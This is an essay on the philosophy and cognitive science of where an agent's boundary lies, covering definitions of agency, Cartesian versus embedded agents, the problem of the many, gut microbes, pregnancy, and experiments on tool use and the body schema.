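# Why the boundary of an agent is ambiguous: bodies, tools and formal definitions of agency

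## What an agent boundary is

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Its environment is everything outside it that can affect it or be affected by it. The agent boundary is the line between the two. Biologists, roboticists and decision theorists all rely on such a line, and they mostly draw it in the common-sense place, at a person's skin or a machine's casing.

A person walking along a path uses a stick to feel the gravel and push a branch aside. The physicist Niels Bohr also used the example of a person with a stick. The description of what the agent does depends on where its boundary is, even though the stick is the same. If the boundary is at the palm, the agent is the human body and the stick is part of its environment, so the agent acts on the stick and senses pressure on its skin. If the boundary is at the tip of the stick, the agent is the body together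 with the stick, and it acts on the branch and senses the gravel.

In *Lifeworld Analysis*, a paper on how to model agents and their surroundings, Agre and Horswill (1997) wrote that a person's environment begins where the person ends, "at my skin, perhaps". They gave it no clear outer limit, since a distant event that reaches someone by telephone is also part of it. The inner boundary, which they qualified with "perhaps", is harder to settle.

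### Three conditions for agency

A well-known AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. To apply that definition, someone must already have decided which parts are the sensors and effectors, and so where the agent stops. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, objected that most definitions lean in this way on words they leave undefined. They proposed three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

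- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer having to do it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates that exchange by goals or norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

They tried the conditions on five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
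|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering along a chemical gradient to feed itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition makes a system an agent only "for a particular coupling" with its environment, so a person whose tremor does not count as agency would still count as an agent when reaching for a cup.

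Asymmetry gave Barandiaran and colleagues the most trouble. Supplying the energy cannot be the mark of an action, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistical measures of influence also struggle: apart from a split second at the edge, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way. Their solution was to look for the system that changes the terms of the interaction:

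dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for some p in Q, during an interval T

Here S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that constrain how they interact. The first two equations have the same form, so they can't be used to distinguish the agent from its environment. The third equation breaks this symmetry. In the diver's case, contracting muscles change one of the conditions (there is no longer ground underfoot), and gravity then pulls the diver down.

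But S appears in all three lines, and we can't say whether S did the changing until we have settled which variables belong to S. Norms raise the same problem because they have to be the norms of something. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore treat individuality as a precondition of the other two. They also concede that the modeller often decides what counts as a changed condition and what counts as just another interacting variable.

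The boundary therefore depends on what counts as an individual, and an observer can in principle make "any arbitrary separation". An office worker may group a table, a lamp and a computer as "the workplace", though no process in the room holds them together as a unit. Barandiaran and colleagues think people usually call robots agents for reasons not much better than this, namely that the parts are bolted together and the whole does something its designer finds useful. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end.

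To avoid leaving the boundary to the observer's choice, Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes that keeps itself going. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. A bacterium qualifies, because its chemical reactions rebuild its membrane and the membrane keeps the reactions together. A walker's stick seems to fall outside the network, since the wood lasts just as well when nobody is using it. But the processes need not be chemical. They can be habits, or loops of sensing and moving, and networks of different kinds may overlap in the same matter. A practised way of walking with a stick is arguably such a loop, and it runs through the stick. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the status of tools open, so their criterion may still allow more than one boundary. Some researchers go further and hold that a system has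 agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that includes the boundary.

### The Cartesian boundary

Much formal work on agents avoids the difficulty by assuming the line at the start. The result is a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter. Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the usual formal version: two separate Turing machines (idealised computers), one for the agent and one for the environment. The environment machine computes what the agent senses, the agent machine computes what the agent does, and nothing else crosses between them. If h is the record of everything that has crossed so far, each round consists of two steps:

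aₜ = π(h)

(oₜ, rₜ) = μ(h, aₜ)

The agent's policy π is a rule that takes the record and returns an action aₜ. The environment μ then takes the record and the new action and returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Both go into the record, and the next round begins.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist because no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, although its actions adapt to what it perceives.

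The environment can alter any physical agent. Arbital points out that the atoms inside a person are no different in type from the atoms outside, and gives two examples. A mushroom can change how the person who eats it thinks. An anvil dropped on one's own head destroys the observer instead of arriving as an observation of an anvil. Neither event is possible in the two-machine model, because μ can send π data but cannot alter it.

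*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems with applying theories built for Cartesian agents to agents that are part of the world they act on. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in the real world. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, and she cannot hold a full model of her environment because she is smaller than it. She can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

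*Embedded Agency* describes a problem that shows how much depends on assuming a boundary between an agent and its environment. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. A Cartesian agent compares two inputs to a function and takes the ten. An embedded agent that models itself as part of the world may learn what it will do. If it is certain that it will take the five, it assigns zero probability to taking the ten. Computing the expected value of taking the ten then requires dividing by zero, so the agent has no value for the better option to compare with that of the five.

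An agent's boundary is also hard to draw when two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, so that whatever one decides, the other decides too. Demski and Garrabrant write that whether a robot should reason as if it controlled both bodies or only its own depends on how it draws the boundary around "yourself".

Researchers have tried to repair the Cartesian models. The most direct idea is to let AIXI predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations, so that neither has a special status. Researchers usually assume that this fails, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports that they had not proved it. The paper finds few useful guarantees about the action sequence, so it analyzes the worst case.

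The argument rules out a boundary that only observations and actions can cross, but physical agents may still have some other boundary. Agre and Horswill saw a risk in treating bodies and their surroundings as the same kind of mechanism. The surface of the body then looks no more interesting than any other part, and the agent can no longer be distinguished from the larger machine. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, also begins by noting that the laws of physics are the same whether or not a region contains a human, but observes that regions with and without humans still differ, for example in how dangerous they are. Dennett (1989), in *The Origins of Selves*, located the difference in self-preservation. A living thing has to treat only some of the world as itself, or it would waste effort preserving everything. The boundary between two pieces of granite matters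 little, because nothing in the granite works to defend it.

### Vague and ambiguous boundaries

A boundary can be unclear in two ways, one of which is vagueness. The standard example is Mount Everest. There is one mountain, but nobody can say to the metre where it ends and the valley begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) sets out rival explanations. The mountain may have no exact edge. There may instead be many parcels of land with exact edges, none of which speakers have ever picked out as "Mount Everest". Or the mountain may have an exact edge whose location people don't know. The same entry mentions the edge of one's own body alongside those of deserts and mountains.

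The boundary of the walker with the stick is ambiguous because the word "agent" could refer to the walker alone, ending at the palm, or to the walker and the stick together, ending at the stick's tip. Both places are fairly exact, so measuring them more finely would not help anyone choose between them.

The same contrast applies to words. A speaker can settle an ambiguity by saying what was meant, for instance that "child" meant offspring that are not yet mature. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on vagueness, no speaker can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. The distinction is disputed, though. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, since a vague word also stands for many words that are more exact. Even so, the difference still matters in practice for agents. The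 candidate Everests overlap almost entirely, so any of them will do for most purposes, but the candidate walkers differ by a whole stick, and what the agent touched depends on which one is meant.

A dispute over an ambiguous boundary need not be merely about words. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In reply, the philosopher Brie Gertler grants that their boundary is valid and asks why we shouldn't accept both theirs and hers. She answers that the dispute is over which one defines the self, a question that remains even if both boundaries are legitimate.

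### The boundary now and the same agent later

"What is part of the agent now?" is a different question from "What makes it the same agent later?" When the walker gets home and puts the stick down, the agent may have become smaller, if the stick was ever part of it, but nobody would think the walker was now someone else. Identity can also be in question when the boundary hasn't changed, as in the familiar thought experiment of a copy that matches a person atom for atom. *Footnote on Agent-boundaries vs Personal-Identity*, a short essay on the distinction, uses this example and suggests that progress on boundaries will help with identity more than the other way round, because one can study boundaries by looking at the world. It offers this as a hope, without a worked example.

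In formal models the two questions are harder to separate. Many methods identify the notable structures in a system at each moment, then have to match them from one moment to the next. Biehl points out that this is often easy but tends to fail when similar structures collide, because it is then unclear which of the resulting structures, if any, is the old one. He instead looks for patterns spread over both space and time, in which every part makes every other part more probable. Such a pattern already extends over time, so no matching is necessary. But it need not be an agent, since a soap bubble also qualifies.

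### Five tests for drawing the line

At least five tests could decide what belongs to an agent at a given moment:

- Continuous matter: the agent reaches as far as one connected body of material, which for a person means roughly the surface of the skin.
- Direct control: the agent includes whatever it can move or change without first acting on something else.
- Felt ownership: the agent includes whatever it experiences as belonging to its own body.
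- Role in thinking: the agent includes whatever does the work of memory or reasoning for it, wherever that thing happens to be.
- Statistical or causal separation: the line runs where a limited set of variables carries all the influence between inside and outside, so that anyone who knows those variables learns nothing more about the inside by studying the rest of the world.

Dennett's rule was "You are what you control and care for", and some of these tests give conflicting answers on his examples. A termite colony forages and raids as a unit, though no membrane encloses it and its parts do not touch. If a beaver's dam is outside the beaver because the beaver controls the dam's shape less directly than its limbs, then the limbs are outside too, because the beaver controls them less directly than the nerve signals that move them. Dennett rejects that result. People swallow the saliva in their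 mouths all day but are disgusted at the thought of spitting it into a clean glass and drinking it. The tests also conflict in many other cases, from the microbes in a human gut to a language model connected to tools.

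## The skin, gut and microbes of a bare body

The simplest answer is that an agent ends at its skin, and the easiest case for this is a person holding no tools. Even then, "inside the skin" can mean either surrounded by the body or within its tissue. The two meanings differ because the gut is a tube open at both ends, with a lining that joins the skin at the lips and the anus. *Were You a Part of Your Mother?* (Kingma, 2019) describes a mammal's body as a doughnut whose surface consists of the skin and the gut lining. Whatever is in the gut lies in the doughnut's hole, so it is surrounded by the body but outside its tissue.

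By this standard, a swallowed meal is still part of the environment. It enters the body only as its molecules pass through the gut lining, and a swallowed cherry stone never enters. Kingma notes that it is also debatable whether the spaces in the nose, lungs and bladder are inside the body. She discusses another standard, which counts as inside any place where the organism keeps conditions such as temperature and acidity within a narrow range. The body tightly regulates conditions in the stomach, so by this second standard whatever lives there is arguably inside, although the body's doughnut shape puts it outside.

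As with the walker's stick, where we draw the boundary changes how we describe what the agent does. If the boundary follows the gut lining, someone digesting lunch is acting on the environment by releasing acid and enzymes onto the food. If it follows the outline of the body, the food stopped being part of the environment when it was swallowed, and digestion is an internal process. The choice usually matters little, but examining the gut more closely would not make either description the right one.

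### Hair, dead skin and passing atoms

Hair and dead skin pass the test of continuous matter because they are attached to the body. They do badly on direct control, because a person can move a lock of hair only by moving the head or using a hand. Hair no longer carries the body's genome, but a rule that excluded it for that reason would also exclude most of the body's cells, including red blood cells. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) estimate in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* that a typical young man has 30 trillion human cells, of which about 26 trillion have no nucleus.

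The body also constantly gains and loses atoms by breathing, eating, sweating and shedding skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* points out that this makes the boundary unclear even at a single moment. Shedding is slow, so some flakes and atoms on their way out are always neither clearly part of the body nor clearly separate from it.

### The problem of the many

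This looks like ordinary vagueness, but it leads to a paradox. Peter Unger and P. T. Geach each published a version in 1980, and Unger called it the problem of the many. Suppose a woman called Charlie sits alone in a room, and ten atoms on her skin are borderline. Each could count as in or out, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, collections of atoms with an equal claim to be Charlie. With n borderline atoms there are 2ⁿ, and in a real body n is enormous. Four claims about the room all seem true:

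- There is exactly one person in it.
- A person consists of some collection of atoms.
- Each of the 1,024 collections makes up an object, and different collections make up different objects.
- If one of those objects is a person, they all are, since they differ by ten atoms at most.

Together they imply that the room contains either 1,024 people or none.

Geach's argument for the last claim starts from a collection that leaves out one borderline atom. If that atom did not exist, the rest would plainly be a person. Whether something is a person should not depend on whether a separate atom exists next to it, so the rest is a person already. The step about the separate atom is weak, because a thing that would be a person on its own may be only a large part of one when a little more of the same body surrounds it. Unger's argument is harder to answer. If exactly one of the 1,024 is Charlie, something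 must select it, and nothing about the atoms or how people use words seems exact enough to do so.

Unger accepted that there are no people, and no clouds or tables either. Most philosophers think that conclusion refutes his argument. A few instead accept that there are many overlapping people where we normally count one. Hud Hudson pointed out that when Charlie raises her arm, all the others raise theirs, because they differ from her only at the edge of the skin. Normally, if one person could not move without another making the same movement, we would say that at most one of them was acting freely. Anyone adding up welfare would also have to avoid counting Charlie's headache once for each of them.

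### Four replies and what they cost

David Lewis suggested that the candidates are "almost one". Any two of them share nearly all their atoms, and people ordinarily count things as one when they are almost identical, so in the ordinary sense there is one person in the room. Hudson objected that people can also count strictly, and that a strict count still seems to give one person. Lewis himself raised the case of Fred, whose house has an attached garage. It is unclear whether the garage is part of the house, but Fred plainly owns one house. The house with the garage is noticeably bigger and colder than the house without it, so the two are not almost identical, and this way of counting cannot explain why there is only one.

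Dan López de Sa proposes to fix this by counting things as two only if they have no parts in common. Under this rule, Fred has one house. But people usually count three walking routes to work as three, even if they all start at the same front door.

Supervaluation is a theory of vague words. It counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words exact, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. An acceptable way of making "person" exact has to fit what everyone knows, including that only one person is in the room. Each way therefore picks out exactly one of the 1,024 candidates, but different ways pick out different ones. So "There is one person here" is true, but "This collection is the person" is neither true nor false, because only some of the ways pick out that collection. A supervaluationist can therefore agree with Unger that nothing selects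 one candidate, and still deny that there are many people in the room.

One drawback is that "one of these collections is a person" is true even though "this one is a person" is not true of any particular collection. Lewis thought this odd but tolerable, and compared it to owing someone a horse without owing them any particular horse. Critics also object that the theory assumes there is one person in the room when it should explain why there is only one. López de Sa, in *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, notes that Lewis offered both this solution and "almost one" and regarded them as complementary.

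Epistemicists hold that Charlie has a sharp boundary, exact to the atom, and that nobody can know where it is. Exactly one of the 1,024 collections is Charlie. The way people use the word "person" probably determines which one, but in too complicated a way for anyone to trace. On this view there is only one person, and no special rules for counting or truth are needed. However, the view requires accepting a fact about Charlie's boundary that no measurement of her body or study of English could reveal.

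Peter van Inwagen held that particles make up a larger object only when their activity constitutes a life. On this view people exist, because they are alive, but where we speak of clouds or kidneys there are only particles arranged like clouds or kidneys. This suits digestion well, since food becomes part of a person when that person's life takes it up. Van Inwagen also let parthood come in degrees, so that a loose atom might be part of Charlie to degree 0.7. Hudson replied that degrees make the paradox worse, because if each borderline atom can take any value between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many candidates instead of 1,024. Van Inwagen answered that there is no object just like Charlie but with the loose atom at 0.6. It is hard to see what principle excludes such an object, so which atoms make up Charlie looks like a brute fact.

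None of these replies has won general agreement. For most purposes a theory of agency doesn't need an agreed reply, because every candidate reaches for the same cup for the same reason. The doubt about hair, flakes and atoms is vagueness, and it is a problem only for a method that counts agents by counting collections of matter. Fred's garage is different because the candidates differ by a whole room. Parts of the human body raise the same difficulty as the garage.

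### Resident microbes

For decades scientists repeated that bacteria outnumber human cells in the body by ten to one. Sender and colleagues traced the number of bacteria behind that ratio to a one-sentence calculation from the 1970s, which multiplied 100 billion bacteria per gram by a gut volume of one litre. But only the colon is that densely populated, and it holds about 0.4 litres. They combined that volume with the densities reported in 14 studies of stool samples:

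0.92 × 10¹¹ bacteria per gram × about 420 grams ≈ 3.8 × 10¹³ bacteria

A man of 70 kg aged between 20 and 30 has an estimated 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, with an uncertainty of 25%. For a typical woman the ratio is 2.2 to 1, mainly because she has less blood and so fewer red blood cells. The largest unknown is whether bacteria are as dense throughout the colon as they are in stool. If they are not, the true number of bacteria is lower. A 2025 review, *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, still gives the same two counts.

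We can't tell from these numbers whether the bacteria are part of the person. They make up more than half of the combined cell count but weigh only about 0.2 kg, or 0.3% of body weight. If we count only human cells that have a nucleus, the ratio of bacteria to human cells goes back to about ten to one. A single bowel movement removes between a quarter and a third of the colon's contents, and so perhaps ten trillion bacteria. If the bacteria were parts of the person, people would lose a large share of their parts every day without noticing any change in themselves.

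The gut runs through the body like the hole through a doughnut, so judging by shape, nearly all of these bacteria are outside the body. The philosopher Thomas Pradeu instead counts as part of the organism anything that interacts regularly with the immune system and that the immune system does not eliminate. By this rule, gut bacteria that the body tolerates are parts of the organism, while a cancer cell that the immune system destroys is not, although it grew from the body's own tissue. Some biologists go further and hold that the real organism is the holobiont, meaning the host together with its microbes. Others dispute that holobionts are organisms.

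This boundary is ambiguous because the agent could be the human body alone or the body together with its microbes. The choice makes no difference for an action like picking up a cup, but it matters for functions that the microbes carry out. Mammals rely on gut bacteria for some of their digestion, so either the agent or other organisms in its environment do that work, depending on whether the bacteria count as part of the agent. The self-maintaining network that Barandiaran and colleagues look for plausibly includes bacteria that feed on what the host eats and help nourish it.

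### Pregnancy

In pregnancy, where the mother's body ends depends on whether the foetus is part of her. Kingma distinguishes two views. On the containment view, the foetus is inside the mother but not part of her. Barry Smith and Berit Brogaard compared the foetus to a tub of yogurt in a refrigerator. On the parthood view, the foetus is part of her, as a kidney is. Kingma argues that philosophers have mostly taken containment for granted, and that the biology favours parthood. Her claim is about organisms, and she says that nothing follows from it about persons or morals without further premises.

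She applies four criteria that biologists and philosophers of biology use to decide what belongs to an organism:

- Regulated conditions: the foetus lies within the mother's regulated interior, and her body controls its temperature, oxygen supply and waste.
- Working together: the mother's body adjusts to the pregnancy, for example by pumping more blood, and the pregnancy serves her reproduction.
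- Continuous matter: the umbilical cord and placenta connect the foetus to the wall of the womb, with no membrane between.
- Immune tolerance: the mother's immune system does not normally attack the foetus.

Kingma does not treat any of these criteria as decisive, but she thinks that meeting all four makes a very strong initial case for being a part. She distinguishes a foetus from a tapeworm, which might also seem to meet them, because a tapeworm exploits its host, whereas pregnancy is how a female mammal leaves offspring. A different genome does not rule out being a part, since people can have transplanted kidneys and mothers can carry cells from a foetus for decades after the birth.

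One way to solve the problem of the many, in which one cat turns out to be thousands of cats, is to rule that no cat is part of another cat. Under this rule, if an unborn kitten is a cat, it cannot be part of its mother. Kingma answers that philosophers devised the rule to deal with stray hairs, without thinking of pregnancy. A pregnant cat with one kitten inside her would count as two cats, not the absurdly large number the rule was meant to prevent.

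Finn (2021), in *Methodology for the metaphysics of pregnancy*, replies that Kingma's case against containment does not establish that the foetus is part of the mother. The two might overlap, sharing some parts while neither is wholly part of the other. Geddes (2022), in *Pregnancy, Parthood and Proper Overlap*, also criticises Kingma for not considering this. A conference abstract, *Mereology of pregnancy* (2022), applies the objection to immune tolerance. Tolerance can be mutual, so if it marked parthood, mother and foetus would each be part of the other, which is impossible for two different things.

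The evidence from tolerance and from the placenta would be the same if mother and foetus merely shared some tissue, so the overlap reply is strong against it. The reply is weaker against the evidence from regulation, because the mother's body supplies the whole foetus with oxygen and warmth.

Even the number of organisms in a pregnancy depends on the criterion used to count them. Grose, in *How Many Organisms During a Pregnancy?*, counts two if an organism is whatever natural selection can act on as a unit, because the foetus grows from a single cell with its own mix of genes and its prospects of leaving offspring can differ from its mother's. He counts one by Pradeu's immune rule. He adds that neither count settles whether the foetus is part of its mother, since one organism might be part of another. Meincke rejects both counts and describes a pregnant individual as a dividing process, something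 between one and two.

This disagreement affects who counts as acting when the foetus kicks, and more anatomical detail would not resolve it. If the foetus is part of the mother, the kick is a movement of her own body that her goals do not govern, similar to the Parkinson's tremor that Barandiaran and colleagues excluded from agency. If she merely contains the foetus, the kick comes from a separate system, which may or may not be an agent, and her womb is part of that system's environment. If the two overlap, the placenta is inside both their boundaries.

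## A stick in the hand

A blind person walking with a cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip, although the nerve endings that pick up the contact are in the hand. Philosophers have discussed the example since Descartes. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher of perception, wrote in 1945 that a practised user stops perceiving the cane as an object and senses things at its tip. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked in a 1970 lecture whether a blind man with a stick begins at his skin, at the handle, halfway up the stick or at its tip. He thought the question made no sense until someone said what they wanted to explain. An explanation of how the man walks has to include the street, the stick and the man, but the stick can be left out when explaining how he eats his lunch.

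Niels Bohr used a stick to illustrate the problem in physics of where the observer ends and the thing observed begins. He remarked in 1929 that a person feeling their way around a dark room with a loosely held stick feels the stick, whereas a person who grips it firmly stops noticing it and feels whatever its far end touches. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes from Bohr's example that the stick can count as part of the person's means of acting and observing, depending on the activity. Unlike Bateson's boundary, which depends on what an observer is trying to explain, Bohr's depends on how the person holding the stick uses it, so only Bohr's gives an experimenter something to measure.

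### Macaques with rakes

Two neurologists suggested in 1911 that the objects people handle can become part of the body schema, the nervous system's model of the body's size and posture, which guides movement. Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996), in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, looked for signs of this in individual neurones. They trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake, and recorded from a brain region that receives both touch and visual signals. Many neurones there responded both to a touch on the hand and to something visible near it. For some of these neurones, the visual receptive field (the area in which a visible object makes the neurone fire) moved with the hand.

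Maravita and Iriki (2004), in *Tools for the body (schema)*, describe monkeys that trained for about two weeks to retrieve food with a rake. After a monkey had used the rake for five minutes, the visual fields of some hand neurones had expanded to cover its whole length. Other neurones responded to touch around the shoulder and neck and to objects within arm's reach, and their visual fields grew to cover everything the rake could reach. The fields didn't change when the monkey only held the rake, so contact alone can't explain the expansion.

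Iriki and his colleagues concluded that the rake had entered the body schema. *Tool-use: An open window into body representation* (2016) instead attributes the result to a change in peripersonal space, the space close to the body that the brain represents differently from far space. On this account, the neurones had come to cover the newly reachable space. If the rake entered the body schema, the nervous system represents it as part of the agent, but if only peripersonal space grew, the agent may still end at its hand and have more of its environment within reach. The two can also change separately. *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that practice with a virtual tool changed people's body representation but not their reaching distance.

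In a later experiment, Iriki's group had monkeys watch their own hands on a video monitor while they used the rake. Visual fields formed around the image of the hand and, after tool use, extended along the image of the rake. When the experimenters removed everything from the picture except a spot at the rake's tip, the fields formed around the spot. The monkeys also pulled back their real hands when a picture of a snake or spider approached the hand on the screen. Maravita and Iriki infer that the monkeys treated the image as an extension of their bodies. But few people would count a patch of a monitor as part of a monkey, so the neurones seem to be better evidence of what the monkey uses to guide its actions than of where the monkey ends.

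### A longer arm

If using a tool changes the body schema, people should move differently for a while after they put the tool down. *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009) tested this with a mechanical grabber 40 cm long. Volunteers reached for a block 35 cm away with a bare hand, practised grasping it with the grabber, then reached with the bare hand again. Cameras tracked markers on the thumb, index finger and wrist.

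After using the grabber, the 14 people in the first experiment took longer to complete the movement with their bare hand, and the hand's top speed was lower and came later. The way their fingers closed on the block stayed the same, as one would expect from a tool that lengthens the arm without changing the grip. A second experiment with 18 people reproduced five of the six changes. Both groups also pointed differently afterwards, although they had never pointed with the grabber. Another 17 people practised with a 300-gram wrist weight, as heavy as the grabber, and their movements did not change.

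The comparison with the weight rules out tiredness, but not an explanation that the neuroscientist Michael Arbib gave in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*. He suggested that people who have just stopped using a tool move less confidently, and therefore more slowly. The people with the weight grasped with their own hands throughout, so they never had to switch back from a tool. Cardinali replied that the task was simple and that the participants had handled the grabber well from the start.

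A fourth experiment measured where people felt parts of their arm to be, without timing any movement. An experimenter touched 12 blindfolded people on the elbow, wrist or middle fingertip of the right arm, and they pointed with the left hand to where they felt the touch. After they had used the grabber with the right hand, the places they pointed to for the elbow and the fingertip were further apart than before. Arbib objected that their sense of the space they were pointing into might have changed, while their model of the arm stayed the same.

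Two other findings make that less likely. *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* (2025), a systematic review of 34 papers, 15 of which used tools, describes an experiment in which people marked the midpoint of their own arm closer to the hand after practising with a tool. In *Tool-Use Training Induces Changes of the Body Schema in the Limb Without Using Tool* (2019), blindfolded people searched for an object with a cane and afterwards judged distances between touches on the forearm to be longer, a judgement that involves no pointing. When participants walked with the cane, however, distances on the calf also seemed longer, even though the leg did not hold the cane. Either walking with a cane changes the schema of several limbs, or the measure picks up something besides the incorporation of a tool.

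Together, the arm experiments are good evidence that using a tool changes the nervous system's model of the arm. They don't show that the nervous system represents the grabber as a body part. It might plan reaches with a tool by lengthening the arm in its model, without representing the tool separately.

### Feeling along the stick

Luke Miller and colleagues reported in 2018 that people can tell where along a hand-held rod a touch lands. According to *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions* (Longo, Forde and colleagues, 2026), people in Miller's experiments did this more precisely when they lowered the rod onto the object themselves. Computer modelling suggested that vibration receptors in the hand could provide the information needed.

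A rod has only one dimension and usually points the same way as the arm, so Longo and colleagues tried a 23 cm square wooden board. Twenty people gripped it behind a screen between the thumb and four fingertips, with white noise in their headphones. An experimenter tapped one of 36 marked points, and the participant clicked on a picture of the board where they thought the tap had landed. Each person did this 288 times. Their scores measured how closely the judged positions followed the real ones, with 1 being perfect and 0 being no ability. The average was 0.84 across the width of the hand and 0.43 in the direction the hand was pointing. Other researchers had found that people are extremely poor at locating taps on a tabletop when a hand only rests on it, so holding an object seems to matter.

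Another 18 people did the task twice, once with the forearm straight ahead and once with it turned 90 degrees. With the forearm turned, they were still more accurate across the hand than along it, with averages of 0.80 and 0.44. Touch on the skin is also more precise across the hand than along it. Longo and colleagues conclude that the nervous system locates touch on the board by reusing its methods for locating touch on the skin.

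But the grip also turned with the forearm. The results would look the same if holding a board this way simply gave better information about taps to the left or right than about taps nearer or further away. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that the posture may have contributed. They also tested only one object, which participants held still.

Whatever the mechanism, working out where the tap landed is part of the agent's sensing if the boundary is at the edge of the board, and an inference from what the agent has sensed if the boundary is at the skin.

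### Attention as a rival explanation

Some of the evidence for an extended peripersonal space comes from people with brain damage. In a condition called extinction, a patient notices a touch on the left hand when nothing else is happening but misses it when a light flashes on the right at the same moment. Maravita and Iriki report how often one such patient, B.V., missed the touch:

| Position of the flash on the right | Left touches missed |
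|---|---|
| Near the right hand | 77% |
| Far from the right hand | 35% |
| Far away, at the end of a stick in the right hand | 58% |
| Far away, at the end of a stick lying apart from the hand | 31% |

A distant flash at the end of a stick he held therefore acted more like a flash near his hand. Another patient, P.P., ignored the left side of things only when they were near her. When she marked the middle of a nearby line, she put the mark too far to the right. She marked lines beyond her reach correctly with a laser pointer, but with a long stick she made the same error as on near lines. She seems to have treated far space as near space when she used the stick.

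These cases fit an extended peripersonal space, but people's tendency to pay attention to the working end of a tool is a simpler explanation for B.V.'s results. If B.V. was attending to the tip of the stick, a flash there would compete more strongly with the touch on his left hand. A stick lying apart from his hand would not attract his attention in the same way.

Holmes, Sanabria and colleagues (2007), in *Tool-use: capturing multisensory spatial attention or extending multisensory peripersonal space?*, examined this in five experiments with 120 healthy people. The participants judged touches while lights appeared on the left or right. When they held a single tool on the right, lights on the right affected their judgements more than lights on the left. When they held a tool in each hand, the difference disappeared. Many of the studies with patients had used only one tool. Holmes and colleagues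 concluded that using a tool shifts attention to the side where its tip is, and that their results are incompatible with an extension of peripersonal space. Brain scans in *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* (2008) support this conclusion, since activity in visual areas depended on where the tool's tip was relative to the lights.

The result from one of Maravita's patients is harder to explain by attention. He practised for ten minutes with a rake in his left hand, reaching across to the position of the flash on the right. If his attention had followed the tip of the rake, he should have missed more touches on the left hand, but he missed fewer. Maravita and Iriki suggest that the rake had brought the hand and the flash into the same nearby space. But practice may also have made him attend more to the hand he was using, so attention could still explain the result.

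The evidence from healthy people is weak on both sides. Data pooled from seven experiments, in which people judged touches while ignoring lights, again suggest that tool use does not literally extend peripersonal space. But the effects are small, the statistical power is low, and it is doubtful whether the task can test the idea. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* raises a related problem about training. If an experiment finds no effect, supporters of extension can say that the participants needed more practice, which makes their claim unfalsifiable if "enough practice" means whatever amount produces the effect.

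Even people who accept that tools change peripersonal space disagree about its new shape. *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip of the tool* (2023) sets out three possibilities, which it takes from Holmes:

- Extension: the space grows from the hand along the whole tool.
- Addition: the space around the hand stays, and a second region forms around the tool's working end.
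- Projection: the space leaves the hand and moves to the working end.

Most people who say the stick is part of the walker imagine an agent that includes the body and the whole stick, and only the extension account matches this. The addition account leaves out the shaft, and the projection account, which the paper's title favours, leaves out the hand as well. Nobody would say that a walker's hand stops being part of the walker when it picks up a stick. So even a settled map of peripersonal space would not show where the agent's boundary lies.

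### Where the tests disagree

In *When Objects Become Extensions of You*, the cognitive scientist Michael Spivey claims that a tool in the hand really does become part of the person, and he thinks the evidence is strong enough to settle the matter. One of his examples is an experiment by Jessica Witt and Dennis Proffitt in which people estimated the distance to a spot of light. When they held a 15-inch conductor's baton and were ready to reach with it, a spot 39 inches away seemed only 35 inches away. The spot also seemed closer to people who had no baton and only imagined reaching with one. Spivey infers that a tool is part of the body if the brain even pretends that it is.

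The imagined baton is better evidence against his view. If the same change occurs when the hand is empty, it can't show that an object has joined the body. More plausibly, people judge distances partly by what they are preparing to do.

Researchers have also used the word "embodiment" for several different things. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* (2026) cautions against equating three of them: the feeling that a tool belongs to one's body (body ownership), the feeling of controlling it, and changes in the body schema. People rarely feel body ownership of a stick. If it snaps, they may lose their balance, but they feel no pain at the break. A rubber hand on a table can feel more like part of the body than a cane that someone uses every day.

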